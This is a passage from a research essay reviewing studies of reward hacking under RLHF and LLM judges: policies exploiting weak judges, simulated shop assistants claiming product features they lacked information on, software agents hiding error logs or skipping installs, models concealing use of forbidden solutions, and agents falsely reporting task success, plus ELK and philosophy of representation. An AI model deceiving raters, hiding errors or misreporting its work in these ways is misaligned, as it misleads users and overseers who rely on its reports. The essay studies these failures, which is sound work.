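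| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| None (trained on true correctness) | | | 33% | 32% |

In the last row, training on true correctness didn't measurably help this policy either, so the judge doesn't explain the lack of improvement. But it didn't make the policy much worse, so the weaker judges probably caused the large falls. For the policy with 1.5 billion parameters, training on true correctness raised accuracy by about 5 points, but no judge produced a gain that Wang could distinguish from chance.

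The strongest of these judges still made mistakes that a careful person would not. For example, it accepted a solution that was correct except for the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

With more capable models, training against a judge can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%. It peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on true correctness, and then declined while the policy's reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth as training went on.

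This pattern differs from the original QuALITY result, where accuracy never rose. The Gemini judge's verdicts contained information about correctness, and the policy learned from it before learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The QuALITY re-run with the full story might have followed the same pattern with more training. A developer without an answer key would have trouble knowing when to stop training, because the reward doesn't show when accuracy has peaked.

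When a second player, run by the same policy model, argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and the later decline largely disappeared. Without a word limit, however, this critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

### Evidence from people

In the largest recent experiment with human participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) measured persuasion rather than how well people check answers. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's political opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model scored highest. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

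The researchers had told the models to persuade, so this isn't an example of ordinary feedback failing. But it shows that selecting for people's reactions can reduce accuracy even when nobody selects for falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in RLHF, where satisfaction ratings rose along with empty rhetoric and unverified claims, but those ratings came from a simulated evaluator.

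The loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product of adding claims than a tactic that persuaded people. Replies were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, and using the reward model to select replies added about one claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

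## What changes when raters see more or less of what happened?

Raters who see only part of what happened have to guess the rest, so a policy can raise its score by making them guess more favourably. In a simulated shop, the assistant became much more honest when customers gave feedback after learning whether a purchase had met their needs. Extra information has had less consistent effects on automated scorers, because their verdicts don't always depend on it.

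### What RLHF learns from an incomplete view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what determines whether an answer or action was good. For example, someone who gives a thumbs up to a chatbot's web search has usually not seen the pages the chatbot read.

In their model, the policy produces a course of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a final answer or a log file, and forms a belief about what led to it. The rater then chooses between observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with expected value in place of true value. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns this score, up to a constant:

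learned score of s = sum over every possible s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater assigns to s′ after seeing O(s). Two sequences of events that look the same to the rater get the same score, however much their true values differ.

Suppose a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, but raters can see only whether an answer has a citation. In their experience, 80% of cited answers and 50% of uncited answers have been true, so the learned scores are 0.8 and 0.5. If a policy starts adding citations to false answers, those answers also score 0.8. The score would stay at 0.8 even if the share of cited answers that are true fell to 10%, because the raters' beliefs come from the older answers.

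The overestimation error is the amount by which the learned score exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. A cited false answer has an overestimation error of 0.8, and a cited true answer has an underestimation error of 0.2. Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does, and use the averages to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

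- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average learned score.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true value.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive, because it is defined only by the policy's effect on the rater's estimate. Overjustification means giving up real value to make good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

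Their main theorem compares a policy that maximises the learned score with one that maximises true value. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that maximises the learned score must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The reason is simple. For any policy,

average learned score − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

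The policy that RLHF favours has a higher learned score and a lower true value than the best policy, so its overestimation minus its underestimation is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this result, stating that the difference must rise by at least as much as true value falls.

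To continue the example, suppose a policy has time either to check its facts or to find a citation. Its checked answers are true 90% of the time but have no citation, and its cited answers are true 50% of the time.

| Policy | Learned score | True value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Adds citations | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

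RLHF favours the policy that adds citations, and that policy shows both failures. It leads raters to overrate its false answers, and it trades accuracy for higher ratings on its true ones.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the score is learned from unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best policy for that score. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow the formula. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't choose this rationally, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

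Scores also depend on how well the rater knows the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give it the right score on average, even without seeing any of its work. In the example, such a rater would know that this policy's cited answers are true only half the time. Real raters may slowly learn this, but only if they sometimes find out which cited answers were false.

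The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It describes the form a failure must take, but not how common or severe failures are. The learned-score formula is arguably more informative because it shows what the policy can exploit. The QuALITY reward models, which never saw the story, are an extreme case of an incomplete view.

Lang and colleagues also simulated a software assistant to show how the rater's trust affects what the assistant learns. The assistant has to install two packages, and the rater reads a log of the installation. In one version, the assistant can suppress error messages from CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it. When the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors.

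In another version, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python package, prints no message by default. A trusting rater assumes that silence means success, so the assistant learns to skip the installation. A sceptical rater assumes that silence means failure, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Neither rater teaches the assistant the best behaviour, which is to install the package quietly. Telling raters to be more sceptical could therefore replace one failure with another.

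### Feedback before and after the outcome

Raters can be mistaken about what has already happened, as Lang and colleagues' raters are, or about what will happen next, such as whether a recommended product will be suitable. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether waiting for the outcome improves the feedback.

In their shop, a customer chooses between three products of one kind, such as televisions, and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the assistant about them. The researchers also varied whether the customer could see prices and whether the customer wanted the cheapest suitable product, but their main results don't separate these cases.

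After talking to the assistant, the customer buys one product or none. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- **Immediate:** the customer gives feedback before learning anything more about the purchase.
- **Partial hindsight:** the customer first learns whether the purchased product has the required feature.
- **Oracle hindsight:** the customer first receives the full set of outcome information.

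The measure of true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, utility is

price of the cheapest suitable product / price the customer paid

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who buys the dearer one gets a utility of 0.77.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. The researchers trained one version of the model with reinforcement learning against a reward model and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

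| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction, but the purchases were, on average, worse than buying nothing. An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. In one conversation, the DPO version recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the assistant's table didn't specify its resolution. The version trained with partial hindsight recommended the cheapest television that the table listed as 8K.

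An assistant trained with partial hindsight can still mislead users. In one example, a customer asked for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them, and the customer bought the $950 one. A rater with partial hindsight would see that the dishwasher had the right racks but would not see the cheaper alternative, and so would not penalise the omission. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together.

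The training data consisted of 11,000 comparisons of the service at two shops, all made by Llama 3.1 70B, which simulated the customers, their choices and the outcomes. To check the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. If the model agreed with the majority only 75% of the time in general, it would still match on all ten about 6% of the time.

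Simulated outcomes can help even when the simulation makes mistakes. A customer's first guess about a product depends on what the assistant said, so the assistant can raise its rating by misdescribing the product. If the simulation leaves out the conversation, the assistant's description can't influence the simulated outcome. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model, the assistant trained with a reward model still reached a utility of 0.12.

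Some outcomes take much longer to appear than a purchase. Liang and colleagues show how much error remains if the rater sees only the next N steps. If γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The result supports waiting for outcomes, but a rater may have to wait a long time before the limit is small enough to be useful.

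### How people rated the shop assistants

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gives the regret rate.

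| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility. A reward model fitted to those ratings would have had little information about which conversations had helped.

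These results help answer a question that Hosking and colleagues' regression couldn't settle, whether raters overlook errors or don't much mind them. Here, people did mind once they knew, because their average rating of the less honest assistant fell by more than a point after they learned what they had bought. But a wrong purchase is easier to care about than a wrong date in an essay, so people may be more tolerant of errors in other settings.

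The study has some limits. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement and used responses the models had generated in advance instead of live conversations. Nobody risked money on a product. With partial hindsight, raters also see the fact that matters most to the utility measure, so a large improvement is not very surprising. An ordinary chatbot developer would find it harder to know which missing fact to show raters.

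The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the Llama 3 models on other benchmarks without further training. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the version trained on partial hindsight averaged 0.50.

### What the assistant claimed when the facts changed

Several of the same researchers used the shop in *Machine Bullshit* to measure how closely an assistant's claims followed the facts it had. They took 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of each, which differed only in the assistant's information about a feature the customer wanted. The assistant's table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or had no information about it. This resembles the truth test, but it checks a policy's claims instead of a reward model's score.

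The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF with immediate feedback.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, changing the feature from absent to present raised the rate of positive claims by 76 percentage points. After RLHF, it raised the rate by only 30 points, so the claims still depended on the facts, but much less. When the table had no information, the share of answers in which the assistant acknowledged this fell from 62.3% before RLHF to 9.7% after.

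An assistant might make more false claims because training has confused it about the products or because it no longer reports what it has read. To distinguish these, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about each product and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then defined a "Bullshit Index", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech produced without regard to truth:

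index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The belief p is a probability between 0 and 1, and the claim y is 1 if the model states that something is true and 0 if it states that it is false. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The sign of the correlation between beliefs and claims distinguishes that model from an honest one.

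RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model had mostly lost its commitment to reporting the truth but still had much of the information. This seems right, but the size of the change is hard to interpret, because when a model makes positive claims about almost everything, its claims vary little, and that alone can weaken the correlation. The multiple-choice answers are also outputs of the trained model, so they may not fully reveal what information it has.

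False claims were only part of the harm. A language model also flagged answers for "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression that controlled for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in customers' utility before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with unverified claims after RLHF was 0.53. A fact-checker that verifies each statement separately would miss most paltering. But human raters agreed very little on which answers had these features, so the estimates for each kind of misleading language are uncertain.

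This study didn't include a model trained with hindsight feedback, so it can't show by itself that the customers' limited view caused the change. *RLHS* provides better evidence of this by comparing immediate and hindsight feedback.

### Telling a reward model what influenced an answer

Developers can also change a trained reward model's input without retraining it. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) did this for the explanations that language models often give of how they reached an answer. A reward model that receives only the text can't distinguish accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

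In their maths test, the prompt included a "math book" with the solution to the question, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. Llama 3.1 8B still used them. With ordinary decoding, the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

The two Skywork reward models the researchers used, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, made this concealment worse. The larger one gave correct answers high scores when the explanation concealed the use of the solution, and lower scores when the explanation admitted it. Choosing the best of 16 answers with this model raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the rate of admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%.

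Ferreira and colleagues added the missing information in three steps:

1. They replaced the relevant solution in the prompt with one from an unrelated problem.
2. They had the language model answer the new prompt. A different answer suggested that the solution had influenced the original one.
3. In that case, they appended a sentence to the original response admitting that it had used the solutions, and gave the longer response to the reward model.

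A stricter rule appended the sentence only if the original answer was correct and the new one was wrong. In a similar test on gender stereotypes, the model had to choose "he" or "she" for someone with a particular profession. The comparison version replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

The next table shows the share of explanations that concealed an influence of this kind, after DPO on preferences chosen by each reward model.

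| What the reward model saw | Maths, 8B | Maths, 27B | Pronouns, 8B | Pronouns, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Response only | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Added sentence if the answer changed | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Added sentence under the stricter rule | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

The added sentence roughly halved concealment on the pronoun questions but had a small effect on maths. The reward models already scored answers lower when they relied on something forbidden, so part of the reward models' failure came from missing information. This differs from a length or confidence bias, where the reward model already has the whole answer.

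But the method does not directly reward honesty. The researchers appended the same sentence whether or not the explanation had admitted using the solution. Explanations that admitted using the solution and explanations that hid it therefore both lost points, and the policy's best response was to stop using the solution. That is still a reasonable goal, since the instruction had forbidden using it. The reward models also received the evidence as an explicit confession, which is much easier to use than a raw record of what influenced the answer.

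### When more evidence hardly affects the verdict

Providing evidence helps only if the scorer's verdict depends on it. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSReward* with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, and people labelled each one a success or a failure after reading the whole record. The researchers then asked for verdicts from 27 LLM judges that can read images. Each judge normally received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

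| Change to the judge's input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots, or no marker showing clicks | Under half a point, or no loss | 5% to 7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual verdicts. Because a verdict is either right or wrong, each flip corrects a mistake or introduces one. Removing all the agent's text must have turned about 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. With the screenshot changes, the two kinds of flip almost cancelled out. These flips matter more for training than for evaluation, since a policy learns from individual verdicts.

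When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped. The 5% to 7% seen when the screenshots changed therefore does not stand out from this noise, but the effect of removing all the text is clearly larger.

The screenshots may still have mattered, because each of these versions kept at least one image from the end of the attempt. If that image showed the result, the earlier ones may have added little. The text also contains evidence, such as exactly what the agent typed, so a careful judge should be less accurate without it.

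But the agent wrote some of that evidence about itself. The judges' most common mistake, about two thirds of all errors, was accepting an incomplete task as finished. The problem was worst on a set of 284 difficult attempts, many of which ended with the agent wrongly reporting success. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failures in that set. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 30% of them, although it was right on 89.7% of the full set.

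Sun and colleagues infer that judges rely too much on the agent's account of its own work. Their results are consistent with this and resemble the case of the software assistant whose log influenced the rater more than its work did. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim of success and keep the screenshots and actions the same.

### Correcting for what raters believed

If a developer knew what raters believed when they gave their feedback, the developer could try to work backwards from the feedback to their values. In the citation example, let a be the value of a true answer and b the value of a false one. Raters who think that cited answers are true 80% of the time and uncited ones 50% of the time give them these expected values:

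cited: 0.8a + 0.2b

uncited: 0.5a + 0.5b

The difference is 0.3 × (a − b). If comparisons show that cited answers lead by 0.3, then a − b = 1, and the developer has learned how much raters value truth. But if raters thought both kinds of answer were equally likely to be true, the difference would be zero whatever a and b were, and their feedback would contain no information about how much they value truth.

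Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the developer knows the rater's beliefs, unlimited feedback determines the true values except for a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the values that would leave the rater's expected value the same for every observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Feedback can therefore reveal only an average value for these two outcomes, and a learned score could give an extremely high value to the one with suppressed errors.

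Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four settings of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of those three as well, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

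Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features, because people don't usually form a probability for every possible course of events. A rater looking at a program might believe that it is valid, simple and free of security flaws. They assume that the rater judges the program by adding up the values of the features the rater believes are present, while its true value is the sum for the features that are actually there.

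Suppose a rater values valid code at 2 and a security flaw at −5. Program P is valid but has a flaw that the rater doesn't notice, so the rater gives it 2. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about flaws, and a learned score that added points for flaws would fit the ratings as well as one that subtracted them. But if the rater notices the flaw in another valid program, Q, the rater gives Q −3. P has the same features that the rater saw in Q, so the developer can work out that P's true value is also −3, even though the rater still misjudges P.

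Lang and Forré show that this works whenever the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believed were present. In symbols, if

true features of x = sum over observations o of z(o) × believed features of o

then

true value of x = sum over observations o of z(o) × rating of o

Raters can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough across the cases they see. This suggests that people collecting feedback should include some examples in which each important fault is obvious.

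The result assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and what the rater believed about each example, and that the rater can give values as numbers. Lang and Forré relax the need for an exact model of the rater's beliefs: a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large language model but have not tested this. Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind require someone to specify beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended tasks.

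Even a complete correction recovers only what raters value. Raters would give P a score of −3 if they noticed its flaw, but the scorer can apply that score only if it can detect the flaw. In Lang and colleagues' model, the policy has access to everything that happens, so the information needed to detect the flaw exists in the system. A reward model with access to no more than the rater would have to get that information from what it learned in training or from a tool that checks the code.

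## Do these findings show what a reward model's score refers to?

These findings mostly don't show what a reward model's score refers to. The experiments show which changes to an answer affect its score, but most of those changes would affect a poor estimate of the truth and a good prediction of raters' beliefs in the same way. Experiments can clearly distinguish the two only when the reward model can detect an error that raters miss, and the evidence on such errors is indirect.

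There are three ways to read a score:

- **Truth reading:** the score estimates whether the answer is correct, and some of the estimates are wrong.
- **Rater reading:** the score predicts what a rater would believe about the answer.
- **Cue reading:** the score adds up features that went with winning answers in the training data, and stands for neither truth nor belief.

Scores also depend on qualities such as politeness, so these readings concern only the part of the score related to accuracy. They differ on what happens to the score when a policy finds a falsehood that convinces people. On the truth reading, the score can stay low if the reward model has the relevant facts. On the rater reading, the score rises because people are convinced, and a more accurate reward model would raise it further. On the cue reading, the score depends on how the falsehood is worded.

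### A camera and a diamond

The contrast between truth and raters' beliefs comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses footage from a camera and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

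A plan could pass this check by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. To extract that information, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

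- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- The **human simulator** takes the video and the plan, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

Both reporters give the same answer whenever people label a case correctly, so training on those labels doesn't favor either one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") distinguishes them with two imagined worlds that produce identical video. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. An ordinary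 truth test changes the text of an answer, which a rater might notice, but in this example the truth changes while everything people can see stays the same.

Repeated labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose raters choose the false answer in 5% of comparisons, always for the same kind of question. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a translator that always scores the true answer higher by the same margin can't get its average loss below about 0.20. A simulator that predicts the mistakes can bring its loss close to zero.

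The simulator may also be easier to learn than the translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognise, while a simulator needs only the rules for how those objects behave. The translator's task therefore grows faster than the simulator's as the patterns get larger.

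A reward model starts from a language model trained on human writing, so it has information about both the facts and what people commonly believe. To predict that a rater will accept "Canberra" as Australia's capital, a reward model that simulates the rater would need the fact and a guess that the rater knows it. Simulating the rater is hardly simpler than judging correctness on questions like this, but predicting a hurried reader's reaction to a long technical argument may be much easier than checking each step.

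### Can flawed labels still produce an honest reporter?

Christiano and colleagues think honesty is still possible when a few labels are mistaken. If the training method already favors the direct translator, it will still produce it when the mistakes are rare enough. They suggest that a method that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

They also propose ways to reduce the effect of mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, or train another model to point out how the person might be wrong. Developers could also look for the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards human simulation, then relabel or discard them.

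Ordinary preference data falls far short of this standard. Labelers often disagree, and answers that wrongly agree with the user win at least half of the relevant comparisons. Unlike random disagreement, a repeated preference for wrong agreement favours one reporter over the other. However, Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case. A real reward model has limited data, so it may learn the facts that explain most labels without learning the pattern in the mistakes.

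The blog post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* replies differently, arguing that people misunderstand the human simulator when they describe it as wanting to look good. According to the post, the simulator works out answers much as a person would, instead of reading them from the predictor. It fails on questions too hard for people because it learned in training to answer only questions that people can answer. The post treats this as a lack of ability, though it concedes that more visible human biases in the labels make a model more likely to learn to predict what people think.

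This helps because the rater reading can describe two different ways of scoring answers. A reward model might judge answers as a rater would and make the same mistakes. Or it might use information about raters to predict their judgments, and mark down a true answer because people will disbelieve it. For example, people may wrongly believe that the sun looks yellow from space. A model that judges like a rater would mark down "the sun looks white from space" only if it had learned the misconception itself, while a model that predicts raters' judgments would mark it down even if it had learned the correct fact.

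These possibilities call for different remedies. Better knowledge should help a reward model that reasons like a rater, but if the model instead predicts how raters will judge, better knowledge could make it more effective at rewarding persuasive errors.

### Three tempting inferences

A bias learned from raters does not by itself show that a reward model's score refers to raters' judgments. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive texts, even though the researchers found more there, and a reward model trained on such judgments would probably favour assertive errors too. Similarly, if a maker marks a thermometer's scale by copying another thermometer that reads two degrees too high, the new one will also read two degrees too high. We would normally call it an inaccurate measure of temperature, though it also predicts the original's readings.

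We could tell these descriptions apart only under conditions that disturb the original but not the copy. Suppose the original also has a fault that adds ten degrees in bright sunlight. If the copy still reads only two degrees too high there, it is following temperature. The equivalent test for a reward model needs an error that misleads the raters but that the reward model can detect.

Another mistake is to treat a bias that raters lack as evidence for the rater reading. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, reward models preferred lengthened answers much more often than people did. An accurate predictor of those people's choices would not do this. Either reading can explain the bias as an error, whether in predicting raters or in estimating truth. The people in the test also weren't the original labelers, whose choices the score might predict better.

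Results like this fit the cue reading best, at least for the feature being tested, but they don't show that the whole score is made of cues. The leading reward model on RM-Bench detected most of the planted factual errors when the correct and incorrect responses had the same style, and a stylistic cue seems unlikely to distinguish "superposition" from "entanglement". The model could still have learned that one of those words usually appears near Schrödinger's cat, so the line between a cue and knowledge of a fact isn't sharp.

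A third mistake is to conclude from the QuALITY experiment that because a reward model failed without the evidence, it would also fail with it. Wen and colleagues' reward models never received the story, so their failure is consistent with all three readings. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with the story, the policy was more accurate, but this doesn't establish the truth reading either, because a rater with the story would also have recognised many of the correct answers.

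Zhou's LLM judge accepted most of the wrong answers to maths problems that it could usually solve, so having the evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge's verdict will depend on it.

### What would make a high score a mistake?

If a reward model gives a convincing falsehood a high score, we could call the score an error about truth or a correct report that the answer is "true or convincing". Philosophers have long had the same problem with thoughts and perceptions. Millikan (1995), in *Pushme pullyu Representations*, says that explaining how misrepresentation can occur should be central to any theory of representation.

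The simplest causal theory holds that a mental symbol stands for whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs usually cause a symbol, but a fox in poor light can cause it too. If the symbol stands for all its causes, it means "dog or fox", and applying it to the fox is not a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, adds a second problem, which is that some members of the right category fail to cause the symbol. Reward models have both problems, since some convincing falsehoods score highly and some hedged truths don't.

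Pitt (2018) distinguishes the disjunction problem from the stopping problem, which is about how far back in a chain of causes to look for what a state represents. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, which causes a brain state. That state could stand for the dog or for the image. Similarly, in reward model training, the facts can affect what an answer says, the rater forms a belief about the answer, and that belief affects the recorded choice. The score could refer to the facts, as the truth reading holds, or to the rater's belief, as the rater reading holds.

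#### Causes and normal conditions

One solution is that a symbol stands for whatever causes it in normal conditions, such as good light. For a reward model, normal conditions might be comparisons in which raters have enough time and evidence to recognise the truth. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why a symbol should keep the same meaning when conditions are bad. A reward model's score, for example, might stand for correctness on easy questions and plausibility on hard ones.

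Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the dog symbol only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. By analogy, a score would be about truth if convincing falsehoods scored highly only because true answers did. Such dependence may partly describe how raters came to trust confident wording, but Fodor's theory requires it to hold now, not just in the past.

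That condition seems to fail for DeBERTa, one of the reward models Fein and colleagues tested. DeBERTa preferred longer maths solutions but could not currently recognise correct ones, so its preference did not depend on that ability.

#### What the score is for

On teleological theories, what something represents depends on its function, or what it is for. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and its use determines whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge. In animals, natural selection can determine the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food. On Karen Neander's theory, it means something like "small,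 dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value.

Selection also gives each reading some support. The training algorithm keeps changes that make the raters' recorded choices more probable. Truth affects those choices only when raters detect it or something correlated with it, which favours the rater reading. But developers also choose among finished reward models, partly through tests with answer keys, so some of the selection is for correctness itself.

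How the score is used also matters to what it refers to. *Teleosemantics* (2016) follows Millikan in holding that how monkeys respond to a call determines the call's truth conditions. In RLHF, the training algorithm responds to the score by making high-scoring answers more likely. Whether this response is appropriate depends on whether the developer wants true answers or popular ones.

On Neander's theory, the QuALITY scores could not stand for facts in a story the reward models never received. The same reasoning applies to Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, which the encyclopedia article describes. The kimu climb a hill each morning because they enjoy the sight of red. This keeps them away from predators in the valley, which they can't recognise. On Neander's theory, their visual state means "red", the only relevant thing their visual system could respond to, whereas on Millikan's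 it means that predators are absent.

A reward model is also something people made for a purpose. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine's coin detector that accepts US quarters and occasionally a metal slug. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the machine's makers and users want quarters. The same detector could be used in Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as US quarters, and accepting a US quarter would then be the mistake.

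By this argument, whether a score is an error depends on what the reward model is used for, so examining the model alone cannot settle the question. If the model gives a convincing falsehood a high score, that score is a mistake for a developer who wants accurate answers but correct for a publisher who uses the model to predict what readers will believe.

Dennett reports that Fodor accepted this account of vending machines. Their dispute was over human minds, which Fodor thought had meanings that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. Neural networks make the boundary less clear, because people build them but training shapes their internal states:

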